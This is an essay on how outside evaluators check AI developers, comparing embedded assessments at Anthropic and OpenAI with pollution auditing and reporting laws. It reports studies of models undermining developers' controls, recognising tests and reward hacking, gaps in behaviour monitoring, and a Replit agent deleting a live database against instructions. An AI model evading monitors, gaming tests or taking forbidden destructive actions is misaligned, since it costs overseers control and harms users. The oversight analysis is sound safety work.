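In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff.

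OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own topic:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are studying whether models try to undermine their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. The two also have a preliminary agreement for another test of OpenAI's monitoring.
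- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

| Question | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the assessors? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve each member of Transluce's team |
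| Who pays? | METR's donors | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| What can they see? | Most of what Anthropic's own risk team can see | Selected models, data and documents for an agreed topic |
| What can the company keep out of a report? | Certain sensitive information, but it has no veto over publication | Confidential information, and for Transluce all results on internal-only models |
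| Can the company delay a report? | It reviews the report for redactions | It can ask for time to fix problems first |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Anthropic | It ends after a fixed period unless OpenAI agrees to more |
| Does anyone repeat the assessors' work? | No such check announced | No such check announced |

The access at Anthropic is broader than under OpenAI's agreements and has no announced end date. Some terms of OpenAI's agreements are public in unusual detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists what its staff may see, what they may publish and how they can appeal. It also states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. If Transluce asks for more access, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the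 Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

Both companies still choose their own assessors, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules. METR and Transluce take no fee, but Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Gujarat used a pool. Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help businesses adopt Claude. The Chinese monitoring firms similarly had other business with the cities they monitored. The partnership doesn't show that Accenture will be lenient, but it is a reason to have someone else repeat part of its work.

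### What inside access can reveal

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why such tests aren't enough. Some of the most serious risks may arise while the company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, as on the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested. According to Apollo, tests of a final version could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

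METR and Redwood Research's estimates of OpenAI's monitoring coverage support the point about procedures, because those estimates could not have come from testing the model alone.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in that version, said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, and added that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

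The public wording accurately described Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close and uncertain that estimate was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers could not have judged this from the public report alone.

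Readers still had to take much of METR's own analysis on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much of the argument is missing.

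### Why the companies set limits

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Anthropic has also said that some details could help malicious actors, and it told METR that its November redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This last reason has some force even for people who care only about safety, since a published method for faster AI research would help every company move faster.

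Evaluators can also be a security risk. METR disclosed two incidents from earlier in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, someone systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes no sensitive information was exposed. But a small non-profit with access to several leading AI companies is an attractive target, so companies have good reason to screen its staff and keep the work on their own equipment.

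These reasons justify withholding training methods and unpatched security holes, but they are much weaker grounds for withholding the figures that matter most in behaviour monitoring, such as coverage or the share of planted transcripts that reach a reviewer. The rules are broad enough to cover both, and the company usually decides what to withhold. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms from Apollo under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. This protection is useful but may be hard to enforce, because an unfavourable finding about an internal system nearly always contains confidential information.

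The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is a more serious restriction. Internal models caused the Hugging Face incident, and developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else does. The board committee will see those results, which is better than nothing, but the committee belongs to the foundation behind the company being assessed.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is easier to defend when an evaluator has found a way to disable a model's safeguards, because immediate publication could help attackers. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* provides for advance notice in such cases but puts most problems with model behaviour in a separate category. A finding that 20% of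 some traffic was unmonitored last summer gives attackers little to exploit once the gap is closed, so a company that fixes the gap before the report appears should still have to let the evaluator publish the earlier figure.

### What the critics object to

Several researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' topics were very narrow and only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has pre-approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. No assessor can read Slack, where employees talk to one another.

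The pollution cases support this objection. Old emails exposed the fraud at Southern Water and a contractor disclosed the one at Berkshire Power, while both companies' official records looked normal. An assessor who saw only selected documents and approved staff would probably have missed both.

Apollo also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it in another way. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. But employees may be less willing to tell Apollo something if they know that OpenAI will have to confirm it.

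In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of organisations and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but considered the pilot a retreat from Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the assessor's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the agreement. If assessors use that right, readers will at least see how much the restrictions mattered.

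Gyges (2026) criticises Anthropic's arrangement on different grounds, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants are much stricter. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to withdraw.

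METR's finances partly address this criticism. According to METR, donors provide most of its money, it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of the leading ones. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that the organization takes no payment for its risk assessments. In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, so it could keep operating after a dispute with any one company. But it uses a large amount of free computing from the companies it assesses.

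METR can't easily replace its access to the leading AI companies. Even a well-funded evaluator can't do this kind of work without that access, and a company that dislikes a report can offer the next assessment to someone else. The need to keep access could therefore influence METR much as contracts influenced the Chinese monitoring firms.

METR's publications so far don't suggest that it has been captured by the companies it evaluates. METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and disputed Anthropic's account of its own threshold, and both companies continued to work with it. These findings embarrassed the companies, but neither is known to have prevented a product launch. An evaluator would face much more pressure if its verdict could delay a flagship model.

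Amodei compared embedded assessors to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. The two have similar access, but a bank has less control over its supervisors than an AI company has over its assessors. It can't choose them, restrict the inspection to an agreed topic or end it after a critical report. National banks in the US pay compulsory fees towards their supervision, but this doesn't give them a say in who inspects them. Draft legislation in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would make the arrangement more like bank supervision.

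### Levels of assurance

"Independent assessment" can mean a few weeks of tests with limited access or years of inspection from the inside. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a scale to distinguish them. Their paper, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous checks by outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

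The scale has four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems with limited time and access, much as outside testers already did when the paper appeared. Each higher level requires deeper access and justifies more confidence. At the fourth, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, so it could support an international agreement. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

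OpenAI's pilots give assessors more access than the first level requires, but the pilots are short and confined to agreed topics. METR's presence at Anthropic is continuous, but it doesn't belong near the top level because METR depends on Anthropic for accurate records and so can't rule out deception by the company. Berkshire Power deceived even auditors who worked on site with their own instruments.

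The levels also require claims definite enough to audit. Financial auditors can compare accounts with detailed standards, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would rather have evaluators investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as they can. In behaviour monitoring, auditors can already check some claims, such as a coverage figure, because traffic can be counted. But whether a model would try to undermine its developers is still a research question, which suits Cotra's approach better, and a certificate that it would not could give false confidence.

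### Checking the evaluators

Cotra argues for publishing evidence mainly because it lets outsiders judge the evaluators too. Nobody can tell a careful investigation from a lenient one by its verdict alone. If an evaluator also publishes its data and methods, other scientists can find its mistakes, and companies gain less by hiring a lenient evaluator. METR tried to do this in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, although OpenAI restricted what METR could quote, and METR didn't publish its prompts or code.

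The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use the standard to document the terms it worked under at OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. These rules can reduce the influence of friendships and job prospects, but they provide no check on whether an evaluator's conclusions are right.

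Back-checks would do that, and they are easier to arrange for AI than for factories because stored transcripts don't change between the two readings. Suppose one evaluator has reviewed 400 flagged transcripts and wrongly dismissed 20 of them as harmless. If a second evaluator re-reads 50 of the 400 at random, the sample has about a 94% chance of including at least one of those mistakes. The second evaluator might also miss the mistake, and careful readers often disagree about transcripts, so a single disagreement is only weak evidence that the first evaluator did poor work.

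The direction of the disagreements is more revealing. Suppose the two evaluators disagree on 10 of the 50 transcripts, and the first is more lenient in 9 of them. If neither evaluator were generally more lenient, a split at least that favourable to the company would happen about 1% of the time. The auditors' errors in Gujarat were also lenient, tending towards readings just within the legal limit. A lopsided split could also mean that the second evaluator is unusually strict, so a third should re-read the disputed cases.

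The other parts of the Gujarat reform would be harder to copy. Random assignment needs a supply of qualified evaluators, and AI has few. Their skills also differ, so Goodfire's specialists would be a poor match for a task that calls for interviews and a review of company procedures. A regulator or industry body could instead keep a list of qualified evaluators for each kind of task and draw from it at random. Developers could pay into a common pool in proportion to their revenue or computing power, and evaluators could be paid from it at a fixed rate. This would work only if companies had to admit whichever evaluator was drawn, because otherwise they could keep refusing until they got one they liked.

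Companies could start with back-checks, which require fewer changes. METR and Apollo are both due to examine training and monitoring at OpenAI, so each could re-read a random sample of the other's cases, with someone outside the company choosing the sample. METR would not charge for this under its present policy, and neither organisation would need access to a new class of confidential data. However, the two belong to the same small field and may have friends in common and miss the same problems, so the back-checks would be more convincing if a university group or government institute carried out some of them.

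## Measurements that do not depend on the company

A second evaluator who re-reads transcripts still depends on the company that stored them. When outsiders measure the air around a plant, its operator can improve the result only by polluting less or tampering with equipment it doesn't control. An outside measurement also tests the company's whole report. Faulty monitors, missing hours, false entries and unusually clean test days can all make a reported total too low, and outsiders can find the discrepancy without knowing the cause.

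### Air monitors at the fence

Chemical plants and coke works, which bake coal into fuel for steelmaking, leak toxic gases from miles of pipes and thousands of valves. Measuring every leak is impractical, so EPA lets operators estimate the total with emission factors, which are the amounts of gas that each type of equipment is expected to release. EPA then uses a computer model of the site and the wind to predict how much of the gas reaches the surrounding area.

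To check such predictions, EPA required five coke plants, eleven chemical plants and four iron and steel mills to measure the air along their boundaries for a limited period. ProPublica's *The EPA Let Companies Estimate Their Own Pollution Levels*, published in October 2025, compared 37 sets of these readings with the levels that EPA had predicted from the companies' estimates. The measured level was higher in 36 of them, and some of the gaps were enormous:

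| Facility | Gas | Times higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Clairton Coke Works, Pennsylvania | Benzene | 37 |
| Formosa, Point Comfort, Texas | Ethylene dichloride | 69 |
| Dow, Plaquemine, Louisiana | Vinyl chloride | 156 |
| Dow, Plaquemine, Louisiana | Ethylene dichloride | 1,033 |

The companies could have produced these gaps without lying, because an honest method can give estimates that are usually too low. Cary Secrest, a former EPA employee who inspected industrial plants for 20 years, told ProPublica that companies were probably not underestimating on purpose, and that accurate figures were impossible without measurements. Suppose a plant has 100 valves, of which 99 leak 1 gram an hour and one leaks 500, for a total of 599 grams. Someone who tests ten valves at random has a 90% chance of missing the bad one. They would then calculate an emission factor of 1 gram per valve and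 estimate that the plant leaks 100 grams an hour, about a sixth of the true figure.

Companies had little reason to look for a better method than emission factors while those factors made them seem cleaner. EPA has recognised problems with emission factors since at least 1990 and rates many of those for coke ovens "poor" or "below average". An AI developer with an insensitive monitor likewise has little reason to improve it, since the developer can report every case the monitor finds and still benefit from those it misses.

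Part of the gap may come from something other than the companies' estimates. EPA told ProPublica that it had "not determined the cause". EPA's wind model could be wrong, and a monitor at the fence also picks up gas from traffic and neighbouring plants. If the predicted level is 0.5 units and the monitor reads 18.5, the reading is 37 times the prediction. If 8 of those units come from other sources, the remaining 10.5 put the plant's emissions at 21 times the estimate.

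Measurements at oil refineries suggest that much of the gap can be real. EPA began requiring benzene monitors around refineries about a decade ago, and a refinery in New Mexico measured more than 100 times the predicted level. Benzene there fell sharply over four years, until the refinery met EPA's standard in 2022. An error in the wind model would not have gone away when the refinery cut its leaks.

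According to Canary Media's *As Trump delays steel pollution rules, study shows public health risks*, manufacturers collected these measurements themselves at the coke plants and steel mills, on EPA's orders. They could in principle have tampered with the monitors, but presumably only to lower the readings, in which case the true gaps would be even larger.

In 2024 EPA adopted rules that would have required permanent monitors around more than 130 facilities. Ten of the 20 that took part in the temporary monitoring would have broken the new limits. The Trump administration halted the rules in 2025 and had given about 50 chemical plants two-year exemptions by the time ProPublica published its analysis.

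Government monitors elsewhere don't supply the missing measurements. The news organisation Floodlight examined 100 of the largest industrial polluters in four states and found that, for 71 of them, no government monitor in the state measured the chemical they released most. Floodlight's *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air* reports that researchers from Johns Hopkins University drove a mobile laboratory through Louisiana's industrial corridor and found cancer risks above EPA's figures in 14 of the 15 places they studied.

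### Satellite readings of Chinese power stations

In July 2014, the limit on sulphur dioxide from existing coal power stations in China fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most areas, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous "key regions". In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) tested whether the stations' own continuous monitors recorded the response accurately. They compared the monitors' readings with NASA satellite measurements of the air within 35 kilometres of the stations, allowing for weather and season.

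A satellite reading includes gas from every source in the area. The researchers therefore used only 35 of their 256 stations, each of which had at least half of the power-generating capacity within 35 kilometres. They measured changes in log points, which are converted here to ordinary percentages:

| Area | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Fall in the stations' readings | Fall in the satellite readings |
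|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | 28% | 19% |
| Key regions | 50 | 40% | None |

The satellite readings should fall by less because some of the gas comes from elsewhere. When the researchers included only stations with at least 70% of local capacity, both measurements fell by about 24% outside the key regions. So an outside check can support a company's figures as well as contradict them.

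In the key regions, the stations reported the largest improvement but the satellite data showed none. Karplus and colleagues looked for innocent explanations. The result was similar when they excluded the winter months, when extra heating boilers run, and nearby factories had not reported a rise in emissions that could have hidden the power stations' progress. Stations in key regions also tended to report much better compliance after several weeks of missing data, a pattern that did not appear elsewhere.

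This is reasonable evidence of misreporting, but it comes from a small sample. The key regions contributed 190 monthly observations, equivalent to about seven stations. The 95% range for the change in satellite readings is from a fall of about 17% to a rise of about 22%, and the range for the reported fall is from 4% to 62%. The stations' readings could also have been accurate but incomplete, if some operators moved production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor.

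The method could not check the other 221 stations, because too much of the gas near them might have come from their neighbours. Outside readings can also miss brief events. The satellite data gave one value a day, so a station could switch off its scrubber for a few hours at night with little risk of detection. Fence-line monitors run all the time, but the coke-plant standard applied to the annual average. If the level rose to 100 times normal for three hours, that average would rise by only 3.4%, although people nearby might have breathed a dangerous dose.

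### Evidence about AI that developers don't control

Anyone can test a public AI model, and users, business customers and courts hold records of what AI systems have done. These sources can test different claims:

| Evidence | Claims it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of public models | How a released model or safeguard performs on a given kind of task | The tester chooses the cases, and the model may recognise a test |
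| Conversations donated by users | What people use the system for, and how often common faults occur | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Logs held by business customers | Whether a claimed error rate holds in that customer's work | They cover one kind of work and are usually confidential |
| Incident databases | That a type of failure doesn't happen, or that the developer has fixed it | Nobody knows how many sessions went well |
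| Court records | What the system did, or what the company knew, in a particular case | They cover only what the dispute requires |

Tests of public models offer the most direct comparison with developers' figures, but only if the test cases are similar. The independent test of Claude Code's auto mode used deliberately hard prompts, so its much higher miss rate doesn't disprove Anthropic's figure.

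Donated conversations come from ordinary use. WildChat, the best-known collection, came from people who agreed to share what they wrote in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations with five chatbots from links that users had made public. People probably share conversations that are unusually funny, useful or alarming, so faults could be much more or less common in such a collection than in chatbot use overall.

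Even a large public dataset may contain prompts generated by software. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) studied private logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and repeated the analysis on 4.8 million public WildChat conversations. The WildChat data had huge spikes, mainly from prompts with identical templates that looked automated. The researchers discarded everything from September 2024 onward and treated results about individual users with caution.

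Businesses that build products on a developer's model hold better records of their own traffic. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that usage data are spread along a supply chain. The language-learning company Duolingo, for example, receives data from people who use its GPT-4 features. A business could run its own monitor on such data and compare the result with the rate the developer reports. Businesses that do similar work could pool their counts without sharing transcripts.

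A single incident can disprove a claim that something never happens. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. But a collection of incident reports can't show whether this happens once in a thousand sessions or once in ten million. The number of reports also rises when more people use AI or journalists take more interest, even if the systems haven't changed.

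Courts can obtain records that nobody would volunteer. *Anthropic users face a new choice* reports that, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep all consumer ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted. But the publishers wanted evidence of copying, and a court has no reason to examine how often an AI system disobeys its users unless somebody sues over it.

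### Comparisons with developers' own figures

Developers regularly publish statistics on how people use their products, but Anka Reuel of Stanford University said there was "no independent source to corroborate" them, according to *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which combines seven existing data sets and contains 24,521 conversations between 5,000 users and 52 models. Its researchers found that company reports tended to miss differences between models and differences in how people use a single model.

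*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out that recent usage reports from two companies don't mention erotic content, although WildChat and other sources show that people have such conversations with AI. The companies may have included them in a broader category such as content creation. A company can also exclude a subject by design and say so. Anthropic told Axios that its index of economic use covered only conversations about work (*Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy*, 2025).

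Published figures can differ even when all of them are accurate. In that index, 37.2% of queries to Claude concerned computing and mathematics. *State of AI* (2026) puts programming and technology at more than 80% of Claude's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models. Most of OpenRouter's customers are not ordinary chatbot users, and the study counts tokens instead of conversations. If coding conversations were ten times as long as others, 37% of conversations would make up about 85% of the tokens.

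A better comparison is now possible for ChatGPT. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million conversations that a panel of Americans shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest subject, the main topic of about one in ten conversations. In OpenAI's own figures, practical advice was the largest category, at 28.1% of requests, and writing had fallen to 21% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). OpenAI's "practical advice" could include many of the health questions, so the two sets neither confirm nor contradict each other. To test OpenAI's figures, researchers would need to sort the panel's conversations into OpenAI's categories and compare the results with OpenAI's data for American adults.

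No published study appears to have made such a comparison for the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use. The most comparable figures differ by a factor of about 380. Transluce's judge found severe cases of weakened review in 1.9% of public coding sessions, while OpenAI's internal monitor raised moderate alerts in about 0.005% of sessions. Unlike the fence-line gaps, this one involves different models, users and definitions of misbehaviour. It could shrink a great deal if both organisations applied the same definition to the same kind of work.

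Measuring rare misbehaviour also requires much larger collections of conversations than most outsiders have. If misbehaviour occurs in one of every 20,000 conversations, the whole AI Observatory would contain about one case and the Rutgers panel about 170. The panel's cases would be enough for a useful estimate if its files include ChatGPT's replies and a good monitor reads them, but the Rutgers project has so far focused on what people ask.

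### What can't be seen from outside

Outsiders can't observe how AI agents or unreleased models behave inside a developer's company unless their actions reach someone else's systems. Outsiders can learn little about a stronger internal model with different permissions by testing a public one, and donated conversations won't include an agent's work on the code that trains its successor. A misaligned model could do the most damage to AI safety research in these internal settings.

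Outsiders also cannot measure the rate of misbehaviour across all users, because only the developer and its cloud partners know the total traffic. Volunteers may avoid donating their most private conversations or be more careful than other people. Developers' own studies can have similar gaps. According to The Decoder, a 2025 OpenAI study of ChatGPT use left out people under 18, logged-out users, users who had opted out of training, deleted accounts and banned accounts, which are an obvious place to look for problems.

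In all three areas, an independent check needs access that the developer grants or the law compels. Embedded assessors have some of this access for internal use. For public use, the main obstacle is that the records contain other people's confidential information.

### Privacy, trade secrets and access

Users have good reasons to object to outside access. People discuss illnesses, debts and relationships with chatbots, and these details are hard to remove completely. WildChat used automatic tools to remove personal information, but later studies still found sensitive data in it. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called the court order to keep deleted conversations "a sweeping and unnecessary demand" that conflicted with the company's promises to users.

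In 2026 Anthropic tried letting outside researchers study how people use Claude without seeing the conversations (Anthropic, 2026). Research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR wrote the questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group. A tool called Anthropic Insights sorted open-ended answers into categories, and the researchers saw the categories and their percentages. Anthropic could review the researchers' work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people break its rules.

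Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports a test of the privacy protections in which specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify users from the results and failed. They linked one category to a popular open-source project, but not to any person or organisation. In each study, Anthropic altered or removed categories covering 3% to 4.3% of conversations, mostly because they described ways around its safeguards, and told the researchers why.

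This improves on reports in which the company asks all the questions, but the measurement still depends on Anthropic. The company drew the samples, ran the tool on its own servers and decided which results to share. It also left out business customers and software that connects directly to its models. Because nobody could read the conversations, mistakes were hard to catch. Anthropic dropped one of Oxford's questions because the wording had probably produced misleading categories.

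The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. But some questions that worked well there failed on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. Anthropic also warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name problems even where there are none. Estimating misbehaviour would therefore require a clear "nothing wrong" option and a separate test of Claude's accuracy.

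The privacy rules also make behaviour monitoring harder, because the tool protects individuals by dropping any category with too few users or conversations. At a rate of one case in 20,000, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 12 cases of misbehaviour, and a minimum of 50 would remove them all from the results. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially, which makes sense for studies of common habits but would hide more of the rare events.

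Trade secrets are easier to protect, because regulators rarely need to publish the details that competitors want. Stein and colleagues note that figures on which industries use a model could reveal business opportunities. They suggest an arrangement like the one at Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives combined data from payment companies. An AI developer could give a public body its traffic totals by sector and type of use, and the body could publish broader figures. Stein and colleagues also warn that fully confidential monitoring can lead to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety, so the public body would need its own safeguards.

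Someone has to read the transcript to settle whether a rare, serious case is real, because combined data and automatic categories can't show this. An outside assessor bound by confidentiality could draw a random sample on the developer's servers, run an independent monitor and read only the conversations the monitor flags. For the 12 cases in the example, the assessor might read a few hundred conversations, including false alarms, and publish only a count. Developers' reviewers already read flagged conversations, so one more reader would intrude fairly little. The assessor would still need an independent count of the traffic to know whether the sample came from all of it.

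## Penalties, disclosure duties and people who speak up

A company that finds a serious problem in its own records has to decide whether to tell anyone. Economists have studied this decision since the early 1990s, often using polluters as the example. They found that lower penalties for companies that report their own problems encourage disclosure only if the company thinks someone else might find the problem.

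### When owning up pays

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, consider a regulator that examines people or companies at random. Each violator has a chance p of an examination and pays a penalty s if caught. A violator who reports first pays a charge r instead and avoids the examination. If it cares only about money, it reports when

r ≤ p × s

Suppose a developer that hides a violation has a 5% chance of being caught and faces a $1 million penalty if it is. Hiding the violation then costs $50,000 on average, so reporting it is cheaper only if the charge for a reported violation is below $50,000. If the chance of being caught drops to 1%, that threshold drops to $10,000. If the chance drops to zero, the developer has no financial reason to report if doing so carries any charge, however large the penalty for hiding the violation.

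Self-reports therefore can't replace independent detection, but they make it cheaper. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies have violated a rule and each examination costs $10,000. To give every company a 5% chance of being examined, the regulator must examine 50 companies, which costs $500,000. If the 200 violators report themselves and pay $50,000 each, the regulator needs to examine only 5% of the other 800, which costs $400,000. The rule deters violators as much as before, because $50,000 is also what each would expect to pay, on average, without reporting. Malik (1993), in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution*, likewise found that a regulator can audit less often when firms report themselves, but has to impose penalties more often.

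The formula leaves out the cost of bad publicity, which may matter more to an AI developer than a fine. Suppose an incident would cost a company $10 million in lost business once it became public, and the regulator waives the fine for anyone who reports. Reporting publicly would cost $10 million, while staying silent would cost 5% of $11 million, or $550,000, on average. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 91% for reporting to be cheaper. If customers punished concealment much more harshly, so that a company caught hiding an incident lost $100 million, a chance of about 10% would be enough. A regulator can also reduce the cost of reporting by keeping reports confidential, but then the public learns less.

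The model also assumes that violators know what they have done. An AI developer may not learn that its agents misbehaved unless it looks, so a penalty for what it finds can discourage it from looking. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face days later, from Hugging Face itself, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against the company in November 2026. A duty to report known incidents doesn't cover the ones a company has missed, so companies also need a duty to monitor.

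### Leniency for polluters who confess

Since 1995, EPA has offered lower penalties to companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, a company that meets all the conditions pays no punitive fine, though EPA can still recover whatever money the company saved by breaking the rule. The company must normally disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it. The policy excludes violations found through legally required monitoring, so a power station can't claim leniency for excess emissions recorded by its continuous emissions monitoring system.

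*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) examined facilities that used the policy. Regulators inspected them less often afterwards, and their compliance and environmental performance improved relative to similar facilities. The regulators' trust therefore seems to have been justified on average. But companies chose whether to report their own violations, and those that did may already have been planning to improve, so the study can't show that reporting or leniency caused the improvement.

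In an earlier paper, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. The theory predicts this, because a company that has recently been inspected is more aware that someone else may find the problem.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) were more sceptical. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* compared violations disclosed under the policy with those that EPA found itself, and the typical disclosed violation was relatively minor. The formula points to one possible reason. Suppose a company faces a 5% chance of discovery and a punitive fine of $1 million on top of repaying what it saved. If the violation saved it $30,000, confession costs $30,000 and silence costs $51,500 on average (5% of $1.03 million), so it confesses. If the violation saved $80,000, confession costs $80,000 and silence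 costs $54,000 on average, so it stays silent. Leniency therefore draws out the violations that saved companies the least, and a regulator that counted confessions could wrongly conclude that it was learning about the serious ones too.

### What AI developers must report

Three laws now set reporting duties for developers of the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first in the United States. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose models and sets stricter duties for those whose models pose "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The American terms in the table come from summaries by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) and the research institute Brookings and, for New York, from Morrison Foerster's *New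 York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | "Critical safety incidents"; for large developers, also summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Safety incidents | Serious incidents and the measures taken to correct them |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Under the code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
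| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services | State authorities, with oversight by a new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2, 2025; power to fine since August 2, 2026 |

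All three laws allow penalties for false statements, but they cover different kinds of statements. SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, according to the law firm ZwillGen. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about their compliance with their own safety framework. New York's attorney general will be able to sue large developers that make false statements or fail to report. The European Commission can fine a provider that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

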